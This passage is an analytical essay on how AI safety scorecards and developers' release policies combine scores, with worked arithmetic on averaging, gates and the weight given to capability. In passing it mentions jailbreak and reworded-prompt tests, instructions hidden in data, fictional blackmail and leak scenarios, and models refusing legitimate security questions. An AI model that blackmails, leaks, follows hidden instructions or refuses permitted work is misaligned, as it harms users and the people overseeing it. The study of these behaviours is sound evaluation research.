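SaferAI rates safety frameworks, the policies in which companies set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one, then averaged them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, the highest, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18.

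With a gap that small, the aggregation rule decides who leads:

| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.25 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 | 33.0 | 28 |

Anthropic ranks above OpenAI under the average because of its strong governance score. OpenAI leads under the geometric mean and the minimum because its scores are more even. A vote by dimension would be a tie, with each company ahead on two. A one-point lead means little, since the scores rest on judgements such as whether a policy addresses a criterion "partially" or "moderately".

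The weights inside the dimensions matter more. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a scoring sheet that uses the same criteria, with a weight at every level. Identifying risks counts for 25 per cent of the total, and efforts to discover previously unknown risks count for 20 per cent of that, so a company that makes no such efforts loses at most five points out of 100. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored zero on this criterion in that sheet. In the later assessment, all twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on identifying new kinds of risk.

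The designers write that early identification matters because some AI harms could be irreversible. This is hard to reconcile with letting a company offset a complete lack of it with slightly better documentation elsewhere, even if the 5 per cent weight reflects what they thought the topic was worth. Splitting a scorecard into 65 parts makes such offsets almost inevitable.

For some criteria, SaferAI takes the highest of several scores instead of averaging them. A company that doesn't test its models thoroughly itself can still get full marks by having outsiders do it. This rule is more lenient than averaging, because one high score fully offsets any low ones. It makes sense here because internal and external testing are two ways to do the same job. The European chemicals method similarly allowed offsetting within a group of related hazards but not between groups.

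What a scorecard measures can matter more than the formula for combining its scores. Meta beats Google DeepMind by 21 per cent to 20 in SaferAI's ratings, but AI Lab Watch, an independent website that grades AI companies, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They look only at written commitments, and Meta's are more explicit, while AI Lab Watch also considers things like published safety research. Because SaferAI's ratings cover only written commitments, a company can score well on a commitment that it later ignores. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's ratings.

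### One failure rate for twelve hazards

AILuminate tests chatbots with prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime and self-harm to defamation. It grades the whole system, including any safety filters around the model. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, the overall grade depends on the percentage of all responses that break the benchmark's rules, relative to a reference system:

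| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1 per cent or less |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

Pooling the responses amounts to averaging the failure rates of the hazard categories, weighted by the number of prompts in each. Suppose the 12 categories have equal numbers of prompts and the reference system breaks the rules in 1 per cent of responses in each. A chatbot that never fails in 11 categories but helps with weapons of mass destruction in 6 per cent of its responses to weapons prompts has an overall failure rate of 0.5 per cent and an overall grade of Very Good. On weapons alone, its failure rate is six times the reference system's, and its grade is Poor.

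MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a reader who opens the detailed report will see the Poor grade. But the single grade is meant for the people least likely to open that report. Ghosh and colleagues write that the grade is there to help people without technical knowledge answer questions like "Should I release this system?"

Pooling also treats all failures alike. Under MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a response that gives financial advice without a disclaimer counts as one failure, and so does a response that enables someone to create a weapon that kills indiscriminately. Ghosh and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded one, which would help if the grades reflected severity.

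If a system's overall grade were its worst hazard grade, random variation would often lower it. Suppose a chatbot is exactly as safe as the reference, failing 1 per cent of the time, and faces 1,000 prompts per hazard. It would fail ten times per hazard on average, but about 8 per cent of the time it would fail 15 or more times by chance, which earns a Fair. Across 12 hazards, the chance of at least one Fair is nearly two in three. The software that marks the responses adds further errors, mostly by flagging safe responses as unsafe. A stricter rule would need either more prompts for the most important hazards or a minimum grade for those hazards alone.

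Another problem for release decisions is that the grades depend on a reference system, whose failure rate is the higher of those of the two best-scoring small open models. When those models improve, the standard rises. A chatbot that fails 0.9 per cent of the time gets a Good against a reference of 1 per cent, but the same chatbot gets a Fair if the reference falls to 0.6 per cent. This is useful for encouraging progress, but the grade gives little indication of whether a 0.9 per cent failure rate is safe enough.

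### Libra-Leaderboard's distance from perfect

Libra-Leaderboard's designers wanted to stop developers from climbing a ranking on capability alone. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, ranked 26 models from 14 organisations, using 57 sets of safety tests along with measures of capability. For capability x and safety y, each between 0 and 1, the overall score is

1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)/2)

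The formula takes a model's shortfall from a perfect score on each side, squares both, averages them, takes the square root and subtracts the result from 1. Squaring makes one large shortfall cost more than two medium ones. Li and colleagues compared this with a simple average and with the root mean square, which squares the scores instead of the shortfalls:

| Rule | Capability 0.95, safety 0.60 | Both 0.75 | Capability 1, safety 0 |
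|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.775 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Root mean square | 0.795 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Libra's formula | 0.715 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The model with uneven scores wins under the average but loses under Libra's formula, as the designers intended. The root mean square is worse than neutral because it rewards uneven scores.

The formula still allows a good deal of offsetting. A model with perfect capability and a safety score of 0.65 gets 0.753, which beats a model with 0.75 on both. A model with perfect capability and a safety score of zero still gets 0.29. On the two-profile test from the sustainability review, that is 59 per cent of what a balanced model with the same average gets. The geometric mean and the minimum would both give the unbalanced model zero.

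The number of capability points needed to offset one lost point of safety is (1 − y)/(1 − x), where x is capability and y is safety. For the model with 0.95 for capability and 0.60 for safety, that is 0.40/0.05, or eight points. The number is high because capability is nearly perfect, not because safety is low. A model with 0.50 for capability and 0.10 for safety needs only 1.8 points, while under the geometric mean it would need five. So Libra's formula penalizes lost safety most in very capable models, and surprisingly little in mediocre models with very low safety.

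Haonan Li, one of the designers, said in *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025), a news item from MBZUAI, the university that supported the project, that the overall score "penalizes discrepancies between capability and safety scores". This is true only when two models have the same average. If a model scores 0.60 on both and its developer raises only capability, to 0.95, the gap grows from zero to 0.35, but the overall score still rises from 0.60 to 0.715. A developer can therefore raise the score without improving safety, though by less than under an average.

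The formula also does not limit how much a high score on one safety test can offset a low score on another. Li and colleagues average each model's safety test scores, and about a third of the tests were so easy that models scored above 0.9 on average. The top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most of the tests but poorly on one that measures whether a model can keep its prompt secret.

The team planned to refresh the tests every quarter and release the old ones, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. MBZUAI again promised regular updates in February 2025, but no later edition seems to have appeared. The ranking is now of historical interest because its models are about two years old, but its formula is still a rare attempt to penalize unsafe capability.

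Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard*, from a company that sells AI security products, includes a ratio that divides a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by the average success rate of attacks on the model. A model with an MMLU score of 90 and an attack success rate of 30 per cent gets 3, the same as one with 60 and 20 per cent. For a given MMLU score, a higher attack success rate makes further increases easier to offset, whereas a measure meant to discourage bad safety scores would make them harder to offset. At an MMLU score of 90, offsetting one more percentage point takes three more MMLU points when the rate is 30 per cent, but only one and a half when it is 60 per cent.

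### Letting random weights vote

Preference sampling uses many sets of weights because nobody knows the right ones. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) compares it to a hiring panel whose members value different things. A computer draws a random set of weights that add up to 1, calculates each model's weighted sum and records which model ranks first, then repeats this thousands of times. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of draws in which it ranks first.

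Users can express what they care about by setting the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution that generates the weights, one for each criterion. When every parameter is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. In one of Steinle's tests, raising the privacy parameter to 10 and leaving the other five at 1 gave Llama 2 a score of 99.3 per cent, because it had the best privacy results.

Each draw uses a weighted sum, so a strong score can fully make up for a weak one. For example, model P beats model Q whenever its weighted leads on capability, honesty and privacy add up to more than its weighted 40-point deficit on misuse resistance. With all combinations of weights equally likely, that happens in 59 per cent of draws. If P's misuse resistance fell to 0, P would still win 42 per cent of draws, which would be its trustworthiness score. Putting a larger parameter on misuse resistance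 would lower that figure, but it would not set a minimum acceptable score for misuse resistance.

The method is also hard on all-rounders. Steinle applied it to results for 21 models from TrustLLM, a set of tests covering truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. These were the scores of some of the models:

| Model | Rank by average | Share of draws won |
|---|---|---|
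| GPT-4 | 1st | 44.9% |
| Ernie | 2nd | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3rd | 18.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11th | 13.2% |
| Open Assistant 12B | 17th | 9.8% |

Ernie came second on average but won none of the draws. Open Assistant had the lowest scores of all 21 models on both truthfulness and machine ethics, yet it finished fifth because it had the best fairness score and some draws put most of the weight on fairness. This is backwards for a safety scorecard, because one excellent result can give a high rank to a model that fails elsewhere, while a model with no serious weakness may get no credit.

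Steinle found that eleven of the TrustLLM models were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model did at least as well on everything and better on something. Only five of them ever won a draw, even after 100 million draws. Steinle assumed that every Pareto-optimal model would eventually win, so he calls this result surprising and concludes that the other six don't deserve to count as trustworthy.

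With a weighted sum, some Pareto-optimal models can't come first under any weights. Suppose three models score 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 45 and 45 on safety and privacy. None of them beats another on both, so all three are Pareto optimal. But whatever the weights, one of the two specialists scores at least 50, so the balanced model, which always scores 45, never comes first. The method therefore gives the balanced model a trustworthiness of zero and gives 50 per cent to the model that scores 0 on safety, though a cautious buyer might well prefer the balanced one.

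Like Copeland's rule, preference sampling gives results that depend on which other models are in the table. Steinle suspects that GPT-3.5 took wins from GPT-4 in a second set of tests. If P's developer entered a near-copy of P that won half of P's draws, P and the copy would each have about 29 per cent, and Q would move into first place with 41 per cent.

Random draws of the weights are useful for checking how much a ranking depends on them. If one model wins 95 per cent of the draws, the exact weights hardly matter. If P wins 59 per cent and Q wins 41, the people running the scorecard have to decide how much weight to give misuse resistance, because more random draws can't settle that.

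## Should capability count in a model's favour at all?

Capability should count in a model's favour when somebody is choosing a tool, but not in a safety score. A more capable model is more useful, but it can also do more damage when it misbehaves. Extra capability can therefore make a model better or worse depending on how safe it is, which a weighted sum can't represent. Capability already raises scores on some safety tests, so a scorecard that adds it as a separate criterion may count it twice.

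### Three ways to treat capability

Libra-Leaderboard treats capability as a benefit to weigh against safety. This makes sense for a company choosing a coding assistant, because the company has no use for a perfectly safe model that can't write code.

Most safety scorecards leave capability out, and this alone can change which model wins. Model P narrowly beats Model Q on the average of all four criteria, but Q wins by 69.3 to 63.3 when capability is left out.

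A scorecard can also treat capability as making unsafe behaviour more dangerous. A model that agrees to help with a cyberattack but can't write working code does little harm. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report says that large performance gains amplify potential risks. Similarly, developers' safety policies set capability thresholds above which a model needs new safeguards, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The ratings depend partly on how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

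Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers. Its post *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that in 2025 reasoning models scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety, a pattern that a safety score alone would not show. Concordia puts a model on its "risk frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe, and most of the models there are reasoning models.

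### When extra capability makes a model worse

In a weighted sum, a point of capability is worth the same whatever the model's safety score. That is wrong if capability multiplies harm. Suppose a model does good in proportion to its capability times its safety score, and harm in proportion to its capability times its shortfall from perfect safety. Subtracting the harm from the good, and dividing by 100, gives these results:

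| | Capability 40 | Capability 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety 80 | 24 | 54 |
| Safety 30 | −16 | −36 |

Fifty extra points of capability raise the safe model's result by 30 and lower the unsafe model's by 20. This violates preferential independence, which Munda said index builders rarely test for. Here it requires that if high capability is better than low capability at one safety score, it is also better at every other.

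No weighted sum can reproduce the table, because raising capability from 40 to 90 changes the sum by the same amount in both rows. This remains true if each score is first converted to a different scale. A geometric mean can't reproduce the table either, because it also assumes preferential independence.

The problem is milder if capability always makes things worse, but more so in an unsafe model. A weighted sum of the raw scores still gets the size of the effect wrong, but a formula that multiplies the scores can work. Whether capability increases or reduces harm may also depend on the kind of harm. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) points out that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm when used maliciously.

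In the example, a gate that requires a safety score above 50 removes the difficulty. Extra capability then improves every model that passes, so a weighted sum at least gives capability the correct sign.

### The Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard that EuroSafeAI hosts, lets users choose whether to leave capability out or count it against a model. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. The index covers 18 models and draws 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped into four categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

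Models may have seen public benchmarks in training, so the researchers don't count answers to the original items. They rewrite each item in four ways, for example by changing its wording or asking the model to reconsider its answer. They also embed it in a realistic scenario with documents, a conversation history and pressure to complete a task. Where an item has no fixed answer, two language models grade the response. These graders agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

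Users can view two versions of each safety score. The average counts every rewritten version, while the worst case takes only the lowest score for each item and then averages those across items. All 18 models scored lower in the worst case, by 14 to 37 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
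| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma and Llama look equally safe on average, but Llama is much easier to persuade by rewording a harmful request. Some of the drop from average to worst-case score follows from arithmetic alone. A model that failed independently 10 per cent of the time on each of five versions of a request would have an average score of 90 and a worst-case score of 59. The worst-case score is still the right one for misuse, because an attacker can try all five versions. But taking the lowest score also picks out faulty test items. A human rater judged that 83 per cent of a sample of rewritten items kept the original harm, though only 67 per cent of those on manipulation did.

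The worst-case view is less strict than it sounds because it still averages across items. A model that gives full instructions for one weapon and refuses 99 similar requests would score 99. Benchmark scores are then averaged within each category. In the worst-case view, Google's models score 97.2 on one weapons benchmark and 24.6 on the other, which average to 60.9, a B- for weapons. The published overall scores match a plain average of the four categories. If Anthropic's weapons score fell from 85.7 to zero, its overall score would be 52.1, still ahead of Google's 50.9.

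The index also tests whether models answer legitimate security questions but leaves the results out of the grades. On that test, the companies' order is nearly the reverse of their overall order. Mistral, last overall, scores 98.8, and Anthropic, first overall, scores 54.6. A safety score that ignores usefulness gives developers little reason to keep their models from refusing legitimate requests.

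Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and answer a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it doesn't represent. Just 12 agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one overall score isn't enough to call a company safe. This was a small convenience sample, so the result is only a hint that readers understand a score more easily than its limits.

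### Does counting capability against a model reward weak models?

The dashboard has a slider for capability. If s is the safety score, c is capability on a general index of model intelligence and w is the slider's setting, the result is

s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0, capability has no effect. At w = 1, only capability matters, and less of it is better. At w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets √(80 × 40), or about 57. A model with a safety score of 70 and a capability of 20 gets √(70 × 80), or about 75, so it ranks higher despite its lower safety score.

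The obvious objection is that this rewards models for being weak. To some extent that is the point, since a weak model can do less harm. But the formula goes further than its rationale supports. If capability matters because it makes unsafe behaviour more dangerous, it shouldn't count against a model that never behaves unsafely. Under the formula, it does. A rule closer to the rationale would multiply capability by the shortfall in safety, divide by 100 and subtract the result from 100:

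| Safety | Capability | Index formula, w = 0.5 | Capability times shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 57 | 88 |
| 70 | 20 | 75 | 94 |
| 100 | 60 | 63 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 71 | 100 |

Under the index's formula, a perfectly safe model scores lower than a useless one that behaves badly half the time. Higher capability also lowers a safe model's score more than an unsafe one's. Raising capability from 20 to 60 lowers the score by 26 points for a model with perfect safety, but by only 12 for a model with a safety score of 20.

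The formula can also give developers more incentive to make a model less capable than to make it safer. The first model in the table would gain about 3 points if its safety score rose by 10, but about 7 if its capability score fell by 10. The alternative rule fixes the treatment of perfectly safe models, but it still gives full marks to any model that can't do anything. That score may be a fair estimate of how much harm the model can do today, but it doesn't indicate how the model behaves or how a more capable successor might behave.

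A general intelligence index is also only a rough guide to danger, because a model can be good at mathematics without knowing much about pathogens. Capability tests in the relevant field, such as the cyberattack and biology tests that Concordia uses, would be a better guide.

Weak models can also get credit in a safety test with no explicit capability criterion. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks on models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, AgentHarm, gives AI agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89. It also had the second-lowest score on a test of difficult science questions and was among the worst at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden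 in its data.

Combining such a test with the index's formula would reward a model twice for being weak. Emmerson and colleagues avoid this by running AgentHarm without tools, which tests whether a model agrees to help, not whether it could complete the task.

### Do safety tests measure capability?

The opposite problem, in which a safety test rewards capability, first got wide attention in 2024. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They measured capability by the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on this measure matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

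Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For MT-Bench, which people then used as a test of alignment, the correlation was 0.79, higher than the average of 0.68 between two capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. But MT-Bench measures how well a model's answers suit human preferences, and people prefer clever answers, so the result doesn't show that tests of misuse have the same flaw.

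Later studies give mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to behave unsafely and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, found that more capable models were generally safer. It excluded runs where the agent failed to carry out the task, so incompetence didn't count as safety.

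Wang and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of test, and even on how one test is scored:

| What the test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Telling safe from unsafe records of agents' actions | 0.71 |
| Recognising the safe records only | 0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 |

The first two figures come from the same benchmark and measure capability with a general knowledge test. The others combine that test with the science questions. With only about 20 models, none of the figures is precise. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the last correlation shrank to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks rose to 0.34. The 2024 finding therefore still holds for some tests, but not for safety benchmarks in general.

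### Counting capability twice

If a safety test rewards capability, a scorecard that also counts capability separately gives capability more weight than its designers intended. Suppose a safety score is half capability and half caution, and the scorecard averages that score with capability. Capability then has three-quarters of the weight and caution a quarter.

| | Capability | Caution | Safety score | Scorecard average | Average of capability and caution |
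|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 77.5 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 71.25 | 72.5 |

Model A ranks first on the scorecard, but Model B would rank first if the safety score measured only caution. A formula that penalises uneven scores wouldn't reliably lower A's ranking, because A's safety score doesn't show how incautious the model is.

But a correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove double counting. Rich developers may spend more on both, in which case the most capable models really are safer. Removing the part of the safety score that capability predicts would then remove real differences in safety. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another, which suggests that developers' choices matter. A low correlation can also hide capability's influence on a score. In AgentHarm,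 capable models could refuse more often and also succeed more often when they don't refuse, and the two effects could cancel out.

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability. That would help, but scorecard designers would also need to look at how each benchmark scores failed attempts.

### Small differences and large weights

A criterion's effect on a ranking depends on its weight and on how much the models differ on it. A criterion on which every model scores 90 has no effect on the order, even with 99 per cent of the weight.

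*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, compiles public evidence on ten models into seven indicators, one for capability and six for safety and openness. Capability varies by only 0.06 across the models (0.86 to 0.92), while the composite safety score, which matches a plain average of the other six indicators, varies by about 0.35 (0.428 to 0.775).

Suppose a scorecard gives capability and composite safety half the weight each. Differences in capability can then change a model's total by at most 0.03, while differences in safety can change it by about 0.17. For the two to have equal influence, capability would need about 85 per cent of the weight.

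Adding capability in this way barely changes the order. Seven of the ten models keep the places they have on safety alone. The other three, Grok 4, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, are close together near the bottom, and their order reverses.

Rescaling has a much larger effect. Min-max scaling gives the two criteria the same range, so equal weights give them equal influence. DeepSeek then rises from seventh place to fifth. It overtakes Mistral Large 3 because its capability score is 0.03 higher, even though its composite safety score is 0.44 against Mistral's 0.55.

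That lead may not exist. Thirteen of the 70 cells in the table of indicators are estimates, and five of those are capability scores, including DeepSeek's and Mistral's. The three models that changed places before the rescaling also have estimated capability scores. The rest of the evidence comes from tests with different methods, so Ulurmak and Kurban warn against using the table as a ranking. They want scorecards to report capability, safe behaviour and openness separately.

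Safety scores can also differ widely when every model takes the same test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which measures how often models refuse harmful requests, gave 14 models scores from 0.17 to 1.00. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, so a capability score with 1 per cent of the weight would decide which came first.

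## Can one weak safety result block a release today?

One weak safety result can delay or restrict a release today, but the company that built the model usually decides whether it does. The leading developers tend to judge the gravest risks one at a time, so a high honesty score can't offset dangerous biological knowledge. But executives still make trade-offs at the last step, when they weigh the remaining risk against the benefits of a release or the risks that rival companies are already taking.

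### Thresholds that call for safeguards

AI companies base most of their release rules on capability thresholds, above which a model needs new safeguards. A model that crosses a threshold fails only if the company can't protect against the dangerous ability well enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "high" and "critical", in each of three areas of capability, including biology/chemistry and cybersecurity. A model with high capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with critical capability could open new ones. The framework, as quoted in the press report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), requires a model with high capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is released, and a model with critical capability to have them during development as well.

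On paper, each area has its own gate, so excellent cyber safeguards can't make up for poor biological ones. But a lot depends on the word "sufficiently". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, but management decides. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

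OpenAI can also relax the rule. According to the press report's headline, it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases high-risk AI. It can also change the list of areas. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI removed persuasion and said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools. Those measures may work well, but a bad result on persuasion no longer counts against any threshold.

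In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI has since released models under that name, so a warning that a model may reach the critical cyber threshold doesn't amount to a ban on release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases for particular risks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Focusing on a particular risk limits offsetting, because evidence that a model writes good code is irrelevant to an argument that it won't help anyone make a weapon. But someone still has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Ziosi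 and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown dangers and may create a false sense of safety.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under that rule, no benefit could make up for missing protections.

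Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), covers four threats: AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones, AI in sensitive roles that could commit sabotage, and AI that automates research in key fields. For each, it sets out what a developer should be able to show. On known weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet some of these standards, but it treats them as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them on its own.

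Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that assesses the risk from each threat and then the overall risk. The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so benefits can still offset risks at this stage. The policy doesn't specify how much benefit justifies a given risk, and it sets no general level of risk that benefits can't outweigh. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision.

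Anthropic may also argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision. This requirement makes the argument harder to use, but it doesn't limit how much risk Anthropic can justify with it.

The policy does contain firm commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that can automate AI research to a specified degree:

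| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |

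The same safety result could therefore hold back a model when Anthropic is far ahead but not when a careless rival is close behind. As with rank reversal in AHP, the verdict on a model can change because of other models, even when the model itself has not changed.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument, and it can't be resolved by applying an average or a gate to one model, because it concerns the combined risk from all models. Its weakness is that every developer can use it, so if each believes it is more careful than its rivals, none will stop.

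Comparisons with rivals can also let total risk rise gradually. Ziosi and colleagues cite the worry that a shifting baseline creates a "boiling frog" problem, in which each step looks small and nobody notices the total. If every new model may be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, ten successive releases at that limit would raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level, even though each company could truthfully say its own model added little.

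Changes to the thresholds matter as well. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February. The definition now makes clear that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is sensible. But the definition also determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when the commitments to delay apply.

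Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index say Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels. The reviewers call this "moving the goalposts". Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. For Anthropic, at least, the policy itself clearly shows the change.

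### The European code and the overall risk

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable has to reduce it, hold the model back or withdraw it from the market. A developer that goes ahead has to give its reasons in a report on the model. Ziosi and colleagues, who describe these rules, say the code also requires a safety margin, because a model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of what it can do, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

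A margin makes a gate stricter when the evidence is weak. Suppose the minimum for misuse resistance is 50, and evaluators think their tests could overstate a model's score by 10 points. The model then needs a measured score of at least 60. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out of their thresholds.

They also find that companies apply thresholds in different ways. Some stop a release when a threshold is crossed, while others require stronger protection at each successive threshold. Aviation is more consistent because the regulator sets the limit. In the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk instead of estimating the probability and severity of harm directly.

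The more basic problem is how to judge the model as a whole. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that overall risk acceptance "remains underdeveloped" in frontier AI. In their policies, developers concentrate on individual risks and often don't explain how those risks combine, including whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

Established risk management doesn't settle the question. One approach adds up the risks, with heavier weights on the most relevant ones. Another, called "globally at least equivalent", allows a risk if the developer has reduced other risks by at least as much. A developer could use that principle to argue that its model prevents enough cyberattacks to offset the help it gives weapon-makers. The principle is easier to defend when the risks are of the same kind and fall on the same people.

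A developer that limits each risk separately also needs a limit on the total. Suppose it accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each of four areas, and the four risks are independent. A model at the limit in every area passes all four tests, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is 3.9 per cent. The limit on the total adds a reason to block a release, and it allows offsetting only if meeting it can excuse a failure in one area.

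Ziosi and colleagues don't recommend a solution, but they doubt that cost-benefit analysis is the right tool, since it is poorly suited to deep uncertainty, harms that can't be quantified and effects on the wider public.

### Three recent decisions

Anthropic's chief executive announced in November that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This is the clearest recent case of one weak area holding up releases. While the pause lasts, a gain in coding or science can't get a model released to the public.

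This works as a gate, but Anthropic can remove it at any time. In a log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) notes that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require one. It is equally free to decide when the filters are good enough.

Amodei also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to run a copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

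Amodei still rejects a general pause in AI development, citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes this argument but says companies should pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. Besides the size of the risk, they disagree about what it would take to reduce it. Amodei seems to think good choices by developers and their own government can make it very small, whereas Lifland thinks this would take many years and probably cooperation with China.

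For an earlier release, Anthropic restricted the risky part of the product instead of blocking all of it. When it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, it added safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains.

Models P and Q can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a company releases P but uses a filter to send dangerous requests to Q. P has a misuse resistance of 30 and Q has 70. If the filter catches a share f of the dangerous requests, the combined system scores 30 + 40f:

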